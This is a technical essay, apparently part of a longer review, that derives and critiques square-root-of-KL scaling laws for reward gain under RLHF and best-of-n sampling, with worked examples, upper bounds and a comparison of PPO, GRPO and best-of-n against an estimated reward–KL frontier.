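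Doubling the step doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The slope depends on the step's direction and is steepest along F⁻¹g, the natural gradient.

The same argument works without weights. Let h(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 be the relative change in a response's probability. The gain is then exactly the covariance of h and the reward under the reference policy, however large the change. Only the KL divergence needs an approximation, K ≈ ½Var(h). Together these give

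G ≈ ρσ√(2K)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward. The correlation is 1 if the policy raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies from the mean. At ρ = 0.5, a policy needs four times as much KL for the same gain, because only a quarter of Var(h), the share ρ², comes from changes that follow the reward.

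The square root isn't specific to KL. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) deals with the same mathematical problem, the largest rise in an expected cost when the assumed probability distribution is slightly wrong. When the divergence is at most ε, the rise is of order √ε for a family of smooth divergences that includes KL. If a penalty replaces the limit, the rise is linear in the parameter that controls the penalty. In alignment, this means the gain near the reference policy is proportional to 1/λ, and the square root appears when that gain is plotted against the divergence.

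### How small the change has to be

The straight lines that Bai and colleagues saw are only weak evidence that the changes were small, because a straight line can have other causes. In the three-response example from the first section, the approximation K ≈ ½Var(h) gives 0.315 nats, which is already 15 percent higher than the true divergence of 0.275.

For best-of-n, the error quickly becomes very large as n grows. Var(h) is the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Mroueh gives its value for best-of-n as (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is exact when rewards are continuous and no two responses tie.

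| n | K (nats) | Small-change approximation, ½Var(h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 250 |

The approximation fails by n = 10, yet the proxy scores that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n were only slightly concave in √K at much larger n. The approximation therefore can't explain why the best-of-n curve is nearly straight. Reinforcement learning moves the policy even further from the reference. At K = 25 nats, the log ratio averages 25, so a typical response is about 70 billion times as probable under the aligned policy as under the reference policy.

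The argument is more plausible if it applies to tokens instead of whole responses. Spread over 128 tokens, 25 nats come to 0.2 nats per token. If every token contributed independently to the reward, both K and G would add up over tokens, and the square root could hold for the whole response while the change at each token stayed small. But real tokens depend on one another, and a reward model may react to a single phrase. The robustness runs at Anthropic also capped responses at 32 tokens, so a divergence of 25 nats meant at least 0.8 nats per token, and 100 nats would have meant at least 3, neither of which is a small change for a token.

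### The best policy at each KL divergence

The other explanation starts from the exponentially tilted policy, which maximizes the mean reward minus λ times the KL divergence. No other policy with the same KL divergence can have a larger gain, because it would then achieve a higher value of that objective. The tilted policies for all values of λ therefore form the reward–KL frontier.

For one prompt, let μ be the mean reward under the reference policy and let t = 1/λ. The tilted policy is

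π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(t(r(y) − μ)) / M(t), with M(t) = E_π_ref[ e^(t(r − μ)) ]

The function ψ(t) = ln M(t) is the log moment generating function of the centred reward. The gain is the average of r − μ under π_t:

G = E_π_ref[ (r − μ) · e^(t(r − μ)) ] / M(t) = M′(t)/M(t) = ψ′(t)

The log ratio of the two policies at a response y is t(r(y) − μ) − ψ(t). Averaging it over π_t gives the divergence:

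K = tψ′(t) − ψ(t)

These two equations give the whole frontier, one point for each t, wherever M(t) is finite. If t rises slightly, G rises by ψ″(t) times the change in t, and K rises t times as much as G, so the slope dG/dK is 1/t = λ. The penalty λ is therefore also the extra reward per nat that the best policy gains from a small increase in KL. Near the reference policy λ is very large, so the plot of G against K starts out vertical.

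Operations researchers knew this frontier before anyone applied it to language models. In *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, Lam (2013) derived it to find how far a simulation's average output, such as the waiting time in a queue, could shift if the true input distribution were within a given KL divergence of the assumed one.

The exact expression that Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as a disproof of √KL scaling follows from the same equations. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π_t), equals ψ(t). Adding it to K gives tψ′(t), or G/λ, so

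G = λ · [ KL(π_t‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_t) ]

This is their theorem. Whether it produces a square root depends on ψ, and for one reward distribution it does so exactly.

### Normally distributed rewards

If the reward under π_ref is normal with standard deviation σ, then ψ(t) = σ²t²/2. The gain is σ²t and the divergence is σ²t²/2, so

G = σ√(2K)

at every K, with no approximation. Tilting moves the whole bell curve of rewards upwards by σ²t and leaves its width unchanged.

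The reverse is also true. If the frontier is exactly G = a√K, its slope a/(2√K) must equal 1/t. Then √K = at/2 and G = a²t/2, so ψ′ is linear and ψ is quadratic. Only a normal distribution has a quadratic ψ. An exact square root along the frontier of a single prompt therefore means that the reward is exactly normal, which is impossible for a model with finitely many responses. The most one can expect is a close approximation, and it has to hold a long way from the mean:

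| K (nats) | Best gain for a normal reward | Share of reference responses that score above the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2σ | 2.3% |
| 8 | 4σ | 3 in 100,000 |
| 18 | 6σ | 1 in a billion |
| 50 | 10σ | fewer than 1 in 10²³ |

A reward model's score is typically a weighted sum of many internal features, which gives some reason to expect the middle of its distribution to be bell-shaped. But this is weak evidence about the distribution's shape ten standard deviations above the mean. If the upper tail is exponential or heavier, the frontier can rise faster than a square root.

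### Skewness bends the curve

Close to the reference policy, the frontier starts as a square root for a much wider class of rewards. Lam requires only that the reward isn't constant and that its exponential moments are finite for t near zero. One can then expand ψ in powers of t. Writing Var for the variance of the reward and κ₃ for its third cumulant, the average of (r − μ)³ under the reference policy, the first terms are

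G ≈ Var·t + ½κ₃t²

K ≈ ½Var·t² + ⅓κ₃t³

Solving the second equation for t gives t ≈ √(2K/Var) − (2κ₃/(3Var²))·K. Putting this into the first equation gives

G ≈ √(2·Var·K) + (κ₃/(3·Var))·K

The second term is zero for a symmetric distribution. If the upper tail is longer, κ₃ is positive and a plot of G against √K bends upwards; a longer lower tail bends it downwards. With σ = 1, the square-root term alone gives a gain of 2 at 2 nats. A skewness (κ₃/σ³) of 0.5 raises the gain to 2.33, and −0.5 lowers it to 1.67.

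In the three-response example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so Var = 0.61 and κ₃ = 0.276. At 0.275 nats, the square-root term is 0.58 and the corrected value is 0.62. The best possible gain, 0.60, lies between them because the next term in the series is negative. A mirror-image prompt, with reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, has the same variance but κ₃ = −0.276. At the same KL, its square-root term is also 0.58, but its best possible gain is only 0.51. A model that already answers well most of the time has less to gain from the same drift, even though its rewards are just as spread out.

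The correction becomes unreliable at larger K. For a skewness of −0.5, the formula peaks at 18 nats and then falls, but the true frontier never falls because its slope, λ, is never negative. A positive skew also can't bend the curve upwards forever if the reward has a maximum.

The corrected formula has the same two terms as α√K − βK, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. If the proxy reward had a slightly longer lower tail, β would be small and positive, the curve would be slightly concave, and the fit would underestimate the gain at high K. They observed all three for the proxy score. This explanation is possible but not established, since best-of-n isn't exactly the tilted policy and other departures from normality could have similar effects.

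When a response's reward is the sum of many independent, similar token contributions, small changes per token and a nearly normal total reward describe the same situation. The skewness of a sum of L such contributions is 1/√L times that of a single contribution, and the sum approaches a normal distribution as L grows. If each of 128 tokens contributes a reward with a skewness of 0.5, the correction at K = 25 nats adds about 5 percent to the square-root term. If the reward of the whole response had a skewness of 0.5, the correction would be 59 percent, which is far too large for the expansion to be reliable.

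Lam has a related result for outputs that depend on several independent draws from one distribution. The coefficient of the square root depends only on the average effect of each draw, while interactions between pairs of draws enter the next term, which is linear in K. Interactions between tokens might likewise affect the linear term without changing the square-root term, although tokens aren't independent draws.

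### Averaging over prompts

Published curves average over many prompts, and some prompts have a wider spread of rewards than others. The effect on the curve depends on how the policy divides its drift among them. Mroueh limits the average divergence over prompts, which leads to a single λ for all of them. Every prompt then has the same t, and the equations for G and K still hold if ψ is the average of the prompts' own functions. For normal rewards with standard deviations σ_x, the result is

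G = √(mean of σ_x²) · √(2K)

so the square root survives averaging exactly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead limits the divergence on every prompt separately. If each prompt uses its full allowance, the gain is (mean of σ_x) · √(2K), which is still a square root but has a smaller coefficient.

For example, let half the prompts have σ = 0.5 and the other half σ = 2, with an average divergence of 8 nats:

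| Division of drift | K where σ = 0.5 | K where σ = 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One λ for all prompts | 0.94 | 15.06 | 5.83 |
| Equal K on every prompt | 8 | 8 | 5.00 |

With a single λ, 94 percent of the KL divergence comes from the prompts where responses differ most in reward. Best-of-n with a fixed n instead has the same divergence on every prompt, if there are no ties in reward.

Averaging over prompts can also make the curve straighter than the curve for any single prompt. When all prompts share one λ, the skewness correction depends on the average κ₃, so the corrections for the three-response prompt and its mirror image cancel exactly. A set that mixes prompts the model usually answers well with prompts it usually answers badly could therefore follow the square root closely even if most of its prompts don't.

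The standard deviation must come from responses to the same prompt. If researchers pool scores across prompts, they also count differences in average reward between prompts, which a policy can't exploit because it doesn't choose its prompts. If the standard deviation is 1 within each prompt and 1 among the prompt averages, the pooled value is 1.41, which makes the predicted slope 41 percent too steep.

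### What could tell the explanations apart

A straight line through the origin when gain is plotted against √K, over tens of nats, is consistent with small changes per token, nearly normal rewards, or both. The slope gives some evidence about which explanation applies, because the best policy for a normal reward has a slope of σ√2, and researchers can measure σ before training. The small-change argument allows any lower slope, since ρ can be less than 1. But a low slope doesn't rule out normal rewards, because reinforcement learning may fall short of the best gain at each K. If a run gets a constant fraction of that gain, its curve is still a square root with a smaller coefficient. Neither explanation shows that the fraction should stay constant.

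Researchers can test normality directly with samples from the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate each point of the frontier by weighting the sampled responses in proportion to exp(r/λ). The estimated gain is the weighted mean reward minus the unweighted mean, and the estimated divergence is the weighted mean of r/λ minus the logarithm of the unweighted mean of exp(r/λ). If the estimated gain stays linear in √K well beyond the first nat, nearly normal rewards are a sufficient explanation over that range. With N samples, however, the estimated divergence can't exceed ln N. Their 10,000 samples per prompt reach 9.2 nats at most, far short of the 50 or 100 nats that reinforcement learning can cover.

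At higher K, the evidence has to come from the trained models. For a tilted policy, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is linear in the reward, with slope 1/λ. Plotting this log ratio against reward for many responses to one prompt would therefore show whether a checkpoint is close to the frontier.

Researchers could test the small-change argument by doubling or reversing the entire weight update. If the argument holds for the weights, doubling the update should double the gain and quadruple K, and reversing it should lower the reward by about as much as the original update raised it. A normal reward distribution alone implies neither result.

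The growth of K with the number of training steps is less informative. Gao and colleagues observed that K grew quadratically without a penalty. Small, steady steps in one direction would produce this pattern, whereas steps in random directions would make K grow only linearly. But a policy that moved along the frontier of a normal reward, with t rising steadily, would also produce quadratic growth.

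Bai and colleagues also suggested replacing √K with a length in the Fisher geometry, which adds up small changes in the policy and measures each one from the current policy instead of the reference policy. Along the path of tilted policies, the gain per unit of this length equals the reward's standard deviation under the current policy. If the reward is normally distributed, that standard deviation stays constant, so the length is √(2K) and the gain still grows linearly with it. In the three-response example, the standard deviation falls from 0.78 at the start to 0.40 at 1.10 nats, so the curve would also flatten when plotted against this length.

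## What has been proved as an upper bound?

Mroueh's upper bound, G ≤ σ√(2K), holds for every policy if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. The policy can come from PPO, best-of-n or any other method, including training for an unrelated purpose. Unlike the explanations in the previous section, the bound does not require either a small change or the combination of a normal reward and the best possible policy. Russo and Zou had already proved the same kind of inequality for a problem in statistics in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory* (2016).

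### Bounded rewards

The simplest case is a reward that always lies between 0 and R. The total variation distance between two policies, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. For every threshold s, the two policies' probabilities of a reward above s therefore differ by at most TV. A policy's mean reward is the integral of that probability from s = 0 to s = R, so

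G ≤ R · TV

Pinsker's inequality limits TV in terms of K. To prove it, let S be the set of responses that π makes more likely, and let q and p be its probabilities under π_ref and π. Then TV = p − q. Recording only whether a response is in S discards information, so by the data processing inequality

K ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q))

As a function of p, the right-hand side has zero value and zero slope at p = q. Its second derivative, 1/(p(1−p)), is never less than 4. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2(p−q)², which means that K ≥ 2·TV² and

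G ≤ R√(K/2)

This bound is useful only when K is below 2 nats. At K = 2 it equals R, and a reward between 0 and R can't rise by more than R. Best-of-n reaches K = 2 at about n = 20, and the reinforcement learning runs of 2022 reached much higher values.

Mroueh considers the boundedness assumption unrealistic because the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number. Aminian and colleagues point out that a model has finitely many possible responses, so one of them must have the highest reward. Both are right, but the range can be far wider than the usual spread of scores. If R is 20 standard deviations, the bound at 8 nats is 40 standard deviations, while the best policy for a normally distributed reward gains 4 standard deviations.

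### Sub-Gaussian rewards

The more general proof uses the exponentially tilted policy π_t and the function ψ(t) from the previous section. The log ratio of π_t to π_ref at a response y is t(r(y) − μ) − ψ(t). Subtracting its average under π from K gives, for any policy π,

KL(π‖π_t) = K − tG + ψ(t)

A KL divergence can't be negative, so

tG ≤ K + ψ(t)

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality applied to the function t(r − μ). In general, the average of any function h under π is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^h under π_ref.

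The sub-Gaussian condition is ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2. Inserting it and dividing by a positive t gives

G ≤ K/t + σ²t/2

The inequality holds for every positive t, so one can pick the t that gives the lowest ceiling. With σ = 1 and K = 8, the ceiling is 8.5 at t = 1, 5.8 at t = 10, and 4 at t = 4. In general the minimum is at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is

G ≤ σ√(2K)

The number t is part of the proof and is unrelated to the penalty used in training. The proof holds for any π with finite K, regardless of how π was obtained.

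The same argument with a negative t shows that the mean reward can't fall by more than σ√(2K). A small KL divergence therefore limits how far the mean of any sub-Gaussian reward can fall, even if nobody was optimizing that reward.

If σ varies between prompts, averaging the inequality over prompts before choosing t replaces σ² with its mean. For normal rewards, the resulting upper bound equals the gain found in the previous section with a single λ for all prompts.

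For the bound to hold for every policy, the sub-Gaussian condition must also hold, at least for positive t. Mroueh takes this equivalence from Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart's 2013 textbook *Concentration Inequalities*. For the tilted policy, ψ(t) = tG − K. If its gain is at most σ√(2K), then ψ(t) is at most tσ√(2K) − K, which never exceeds σ²t²/2 for any K. So if a reward's upper tail violates the condition for some σ, some policy gains more than σ√(2K).

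### The same inequality in statistics

Russo and Zou studied what happens when researchers look at their data before deciding which result to report. In one example, an analyst measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change and reports the strongest correlation. That gene will usually show a weaker correlation in a new data set, because random error partly explains why it ranked first.

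An analyst has m estimates φ₁, …, φ_m with true means μ₁, …, μ_m, and reports the one with index T. If the error of each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2·I(T; φ))

Here I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. It equals the KL divergence between the distribution of the estimates given the choice and their overall distribution, averaged over the possible choices. The longer version of the paper, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), proves the bound by applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to each possible choice and then averaging.

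Best-of-n fits this setting directly. The n rewards are the estimates, and T is the index of the winner. Without ties, each response is equally likely to win and the rewards determine the winner, so the mutual information is ln n and

G ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

Russo and Zou also considered an analyst who picks at random among the k largest of N estimates. The mutual information is then ln(N/k), and the upper bound is σ√(2 ln(N/k)). Stiennon and colleagues later plotted the rewards of their selected summaries against ln(N/k). Russo and Zou had therefore already proved that a sub-Gaussian reward could not rise faster than the square root of the quantity on that plot's horizontal axis. For normally distributed estimates, both bounds become tight as the numbers grow.

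### Best-of-n and heavier tails

Mroueh obtains a slightly lower ceiling for best-of-n by inserting the formula for its KL divergence:

0 ≤ G ≤ σ√(2(ln n − (n−1)/n))

At n = 10, this lowers the ceiling from 2.15σ to 1.67σ, and at n = 1,000 from 3.72σ to 3.44σ. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula can overstate K, but here that only makes the ceiling higher than necessary. The left-hand side is zero because best-of-n can't lower the mean reward. A lower bound that grows with n needs an assumption about the upper tail. Mroueh notes that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(ln n) for large n if that tail is at least as heavy as the tail of the absolute value of a normal variable.

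For heavier tails, he uses the sub-gamma condition, which adds a second parameter c:

ψ(t) ≤ σ²t² / (2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c

Choosing t = √(2K)/(σ + c√(2K)) in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

G ≤ σ√(2K) + cK

The linear term exceeds the square-root term once K passes 2σ²/c², which is 2 nats when c = σ and 200 nats when c = 0.1σ. Even with the smaller c, the linear term raises the bound at 50 nats from 10σ to 15σ.

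Russo and Zou treated a related case, in which the sub-Gaussian condition holds only for |t| below 1/b. They set t = 1/b, which gives G ≤ bK + σ²/(2b). The square-root bound still holds while the best t is below 1/b, which is true up to K = σ²/(2b²). Beyond that point, the bound is a straight line with slope b, tangent to the square-root curve. If b = 0.1σ, the line begins at 50 nats, so a run that stops earlier may show no effect of the heavier tail. With tails heavier than exponential, ψ(t) is infinite for every positive t and this method gives no bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* deals with such rewards.

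Mroueh concludes that only a reference policy whose rewards have a heavier upper tail would raise the ceiling above a square root. A reference policy with a larger σ would raise the ceiling, provided that its rewards really are more varied.

### Gains measured from samples

In practice, researchers measure a gain from a limited number of responses, and by chance the measured gain may exceed the bound. Mroueh gives a version for m responses from the reference policy and m from the tilted policy with t = 1/λ > 1. It uses the Rényi divergence,

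D_α = (1/(α−1)) · ln Σ π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α)

which approaches K as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α rises. For any margin s > 0, the inequality

measured gain ≤ σ√(2K) + (D_t − K)/t + 2s

holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ms²/(2σ²)) − e^(−m(t−1)s), where D_t is the Rényi divergence with α = t.

The middle term doesn't shrink as m grows, and it can be large. For a normal reward with σ = 1, the policy with t = 2 gains 2 in reward at a KL divergence of 2 nats, and the middle term is 1. With 1,000 responses and a margin of 0.1, a ceiling of 3.2 holds with probability above 99 percent. At t = 4, the true gain is 4, but the ceiling is 10.2.

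Most of this excess comes from the choice of units. Multiplying the rewards and λ by the same constant leaves the policy unchanged but changes t. Rescaling the rewards so that t is 1.05, applying the theorem and converting the result back lowers the two ceilings to 2.25 and 4.3, and they still hold with a probability above 99 percent.

### Whether a policy can reach the bound

Mroueh lists among his contributions that the √KL upper bound "can not be met". That can't be true without conditions, because the tilted policy for a normal reward meets the bound, gaining exactly σ√(2K) at every K, as the previous section showed.

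The reward doesn't have to be normal, either. In the three-response example from the first section, the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.809. At 0.275 nats, the bound is then 0.809 · √0.55 = 0.60, which is exactly the aligned policy's gain. The Pinsker bound was 0.74 because it uses only the range of the reward. In this example, the gain equals the sub-Gaussian bound at no other positive KL divergence.

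The theorem behind Mroueh's claim has an additional assumption, that the reward is also sub-Gaussian under the aligned policy, with a parameter σ_π. It gives a different ceiling for every α between 0 and 1:

G ≤ √( 2 · ((1−α)σ_π² + ασ²) · D_α/α )

This is an improvement only if D_α is small enough, specifically if

D_α < ασ² / ((1−α)σ_π² + ασ²) · K

For a normal reward, tilting doesn't change the spread, so σ_π = σ. The Rényi divergence is exactly αK, so the two sides of the condition are equal and every α gives the same ceiling, σ√(2K). Mroueh is more careful in his conclusion than in his list of contributions, and writes that the KL bound may not be tight if the tails satisfy the condition. He and Apoorva Nitsure published the 2025 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and in its abstract they likewise promise tighter control only when more is known about the tails.

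The Rényi bound does help with policies that reduce the spread of rewards as well as raising the mean. Suppose that the reward is normal with σ = 1 under π_ref, and that the aligned policy raises its mean by 2 but cuts its variance to 0.1. The KL divergence is 2.70 nats, so the ordinary ceiling is 2.32. As α approaches 0, the Rényi ceiling becomes

G ≤ σ_π √( 2 · KL(π_ref‖π) )

which is 2.16 here, closer to the true gain of 2.

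For best-of-n with a normal reward, the Rényi bound is never lower than the KL bound, because σ_π is no smaller than σ and D_α/α is larger than K. Selection narrows the bulk of the distribution, but σ_π doesn't shrink below σ because the upper tail still falls off like the original's. At n = 10 and α = 1/2, the Rényi bound is 2.10σ and the KL bound is 1.67σ.

Limiting D_α instead of K during training can't lower the maximum gain at the same numerical limit, because D_α never exceeds K and so every policy that satisfies the KL limit also satisfies the Rényi limit. Mroueh suggests that it may lower the maximum, and cites experiments in which related divergences gave smaller improvements. Those smaller improvements must have another explanation, perhaps that the experiments compared different amounts of drift.

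### The value of σ

Nobody can calculate a numerical ceiling without σ, which isn't simply the standard deviation of the reward. The smallest valid σ² is the largest value that 2ψ(t)/t² takes or approaches over all t. It can't be less than the variance, because this ratio approaches the variance as t approaches zero. For a normal reward the two are equal. For a reward of 1 when an answer passes a check and 0 when it fails, they can be very different:

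| Reward under π_ref | Standard deviation | Smallest valid σ | σ from the range, R/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-response example | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Pass/fail, 10% pass | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Pass/fail, 1% pass | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Pass/fail, 1 in a million passes | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

For example, a policy can raise a 1 percent pass rate to 99 percent, a gain of 0.98, at a KL divergence of 4.50 nats. Using the standard deviation in place of σ gives a ceiling of 0.30, so the policy would appear to break the bound. The correct σ gives a ceiling of 0.98, which the policy reaches exactly.

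The last row also shows why samples may not be enough to find σ. There is a 99 percent chance that none of 10,000 responses would pass, in which case the estimated standard deviation would be zero. A rare response with a very high reward can raise σ considerably without appearing in the sample. Half the range of the reward is always a valid σ, but using it requires knowing the range.

If a measured gain exceeds the calculated ceiling by more than sampling error, then σ is too small, the measured K is too low, or the reward isn't sub-Gaussian. For instance, reporting the average KL divergence per token instead of per response would make the ceiling far too low.

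### Policies far below the bound

The bound does not guarantee a minimum gain. Suppose the reference policy ends one response in a thousand with a certain word, and the reward is unrelated to that word. A policy that always ends with the word, but is otherwise the same, has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The bound allows it a gain of up to 3.7σ, but its actual gain is zero.

Russo and Zou constructed a similar case, in which an analyst looks only at φ₁ to choose which of the other estimates to report. Because φ₁ is independent of all of them, the selected estimate is no more likely to be high than usual. The choice therefore creates no bias, even though its mutual information with the data is about ln m.

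The Donsker–Varadhan proof also shows how much drift a given policy could have avoided. Let π_t be the tilted policy with the same gain as π, and let K* be its KL divergence. Since K* = tG − ψ(t), the first equation of the proof becomes

K = K* + KL(π‖π_t)

In the three-response example, the policy that always answers B gains 0.3 at a KL divergence of 1.204 nats. By the square-root bound, that gain requires at least 0.069 nats, and the best policy achieves it with 0.070. A better algorithm could avoid the other 1.134 nats. The bound is very close to the best policy's KL divergence for this reward, but a reward with a very different distribution could leave a large gap between them that no algorithm can close.

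It also follows that K alone doesn't determine the gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their exact formula, which uses both directions of the KL divergence, as a correction to an earlier belief that the usual direction was enough. They cite Mroueh and Nitsure as an example of that belief, but the bound is an inequality, so it allows policies with the same K to have different gains. The bound also can't explain the curves that researchers measured in 2022, because a gain of σ · ln(1 + K), or one that stopped growing after the first nat, could satisfy it too.

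### Gold rewards

A sub-Gaussian proxy reward doesn't imply a sub-Gaussian gold reward, so limiting the gold reward requires applying the bound to it separately, with its own σ. This is valid because the policy doesn't have to come from optimizing the reward in the inequality. But the resulting limits are wide enough to allow both a steady rise and a rise followed by a collapse. With σ = 1 for the gold reward and K = 10 nats, its mean can rise or fall by up to 4.5.

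Aminian and colleagues avoid the question of tails by assuming that the gold reward, which they call the true reward, lies between 0 and R. If soft best-of-n selects by the true reward, the Pinsker bound applies directly, with their formula as a ceiling for K. For selection by a proxy, they add a term that grows with the proxy's error, up to a maximum of R:

gain in true reward ≤ R√( ½ · ln( N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−R/λ)) ) ) + error term

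The error term is unnecessary here because the first term is a valid upper bound on its own. Their ceiling for K holds for any bounded reward used for selection, and Pinsker's inequality applies to the true reward under any policy. A bad proxy can still produce a policy whose true reward is far below the bound. For ordinary best-of-n, the first term is R√(½ ln N), which already exceeds R at N = 8.

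They also argue that ordinary best-of-n is preferable to the soft version when the proxy is perfect, because its upper bound is higher. The conclusion is right, but a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a higher reward. A better reason is that picking the best of N candidates can't give a lower reward than picking one of them at random.

To get a ceiling that stops rising with K, one needs assumptions about how the proxy learned from preferences. Mroueh derives an inequality that subtracts a penalty when the proxy overestimates the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues show that, in their model with normal rewards and M comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most about

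σ√( 2 · min{K, ln(pM)} )

where pM is the effective number of comparisons for a prompt. Once K passes ln(pM), further drift no longer raises the ceiling, although more comparisons would.

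## How close do best-of-n and reinforcement learning come to the best achievable gain?

If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n gets 91 to 95 percent of the largest gain possible at its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning has done worse where researchers have measured it. In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the reward–KL frontier for two tasks. They found best-of-n close to the frontier and two reinforcement learning algorithms well below it. However, their method underestimates the frontier at high KL, which makes best-of-n look closer to it than it is.

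### The exact gain of the best policy

Their main theorem is the identity derived earlier for the exponentially tilted policy:

G = λ · [ K + KL(π_ref‖π) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Their proof, which is shorter than the derivation from ψ, starts with the tilted policy's log ratio at a response y. This is r(y)/λ − ln Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This log ratio averages K under the tilted policy and −KL(π_ref‖π) under the reference policy. Subtracting the second average from the first removes ln Z and leaves G/λ. In the three-response example from the first section, both directions of the KL divergence happen to be 0.275 nats and λ is 1.09, so the gain is 0.60.

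This formula requires the tilted policy's own probabilities, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

G = Cov_π_ref( r, e^(r/λ)/Z )

The second quantity is the factor by which tilting multiplies a response's probability, which is 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C. The average of reward times factor is 1.3, and subtracting the mean reward of 0.7 again leaves 0.60. Samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate this covariance.

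### Does the identity disprove the square root?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their theorem "disproves the previously believed scaling of √KL". The identity has no square root in it, but λ falls as the policy moves further along the frontier.

For a normal reward with standard deviation σ, each direction of the KL divergence equals σ²/(2λ²). Solving for λ gives σ/√(2K), and so

G = λ · 2K = σ√(2K)

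With σ = 1, the Jeffreys divergence rises from 4 nats at K = 2 to 16 nats at K = 8, but λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the gain only doubles, from 2 to 4. The identity therefore gives exactly the square-root scaling it is supposed to disprove. This scaling also holds for other rewards close to the reference policy, because the two directions of the divergence are almost equal there and λ is close to σ/√(2K).

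The identity shows that no single square-root law holds for every reward distribution, as the three-response example, with its flattening frontier, already showed. The upper bound and the result for normal rewards still hold.

The paper's main plot compares the estimated frontier with three alignment methods but not with a square-root curve, so it doesn't show whether the square root describes the two tasks. On the safety task, the estimated frontier ends at a gain of 2.764 and a KL divergence of 9.14 nats. The normal formula gives that gain if the typical standard deviation of the reward within a prompt is 0.65. On the summarization task, the frontier ends at a gain of 0.387 and 7.96 nats, which would require a standard deviation of 0.097. One could calculate the actual standard deviations from the same samples, and a large mismatch with these values would be evidence against the square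 root.

### Estimating the frontier from samples

The earlier estimates of the gain, Ĝ, and the divergence, K̂, come from N reference responses weighted in proportion to e^(r/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both converge to the true values as N grows. With 10 or 100 responses per prompt, the estimated frontier was too low and ended too early. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly overlapped over most of the range, so they concluded that about 1,000 are enough.

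The overlap is weak evidence about what happens at high KL. K̂ is algebraically identical to Phan and colleagues' estimate D, so it can't exceed ln N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.2 for 10,000. A policy at K nats relies on roughly the top e^−K of the reference policy's output. Among 10,000 responses, that is about 67 at 5 nats and three at 8 nats.

On average, Ĝ equals the gain of soft best-of-N with the same λ, and by the result of Phan and colleagues, the average of K̂ is at least that policy's KL divergence. On average, each estimated point therefore pairs a gain that a real policy achieves with a KL divergence at least as large as that policy needs, so the estimated frontier lies on or below the true one. Some policies may therefore lie in the region above the curve that Monteiro Paes and colleagues shade as unachievable.

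The problem is worst when λ is very small. The top response then gets all the weight, and Ĝ becomes the gain of best-of-10,000. The estimated frontier puts this gain at a divergence of 9.2 nats, but best-of-10,000 reaches it at only 8.2 nats if there are no ties. Best-of-n must therefore appear on or above the estimated frontier near its right-hand end, whatever the reward distribution. For a normal reward, the true frontier at 9.2 nats is 4.29σ and the estimate is 3.85σ, about 10 percent too low.

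The problem can appear at a lower average KL when the spread differs between prompts. In the earlier example, where half the prompts have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2, an average of 5 nats requires 9.4 nats on the σ = 2 prompts, which is more than 10,000 samples can represent.

### Two tasks, three methods

For summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. The reference policy was Pythia-1B, a small open language model, fine-tuned to write such summaries. The reward model was also based on Pythia-1B. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The reference policy was Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and they trained a reward model of the same size on human judgements of safety.

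They compared best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The highest gains within the KL range of the estimated frontier were:

| | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | Share of limit | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | | 0.387 | |
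| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The two PPO runs with the highest gains on TL;DR were so noisy that the researchers left them out of the main plot. The best of the remaining runs gained 0.187, or 48 percent of the limit.

The near-perfect scores for best-of-n are weak evidence, because the top of the estimated frontier is essentially the gain of best-of-10,000. The estimated limit can't exceed that gain in expectation. It is slightly higher in both tasks, but sampling noise or the use of different responses could explain this. The lower and middle parts of the curve are more informative, and the researchers report that best-of-n lay on or near the frontier there too.

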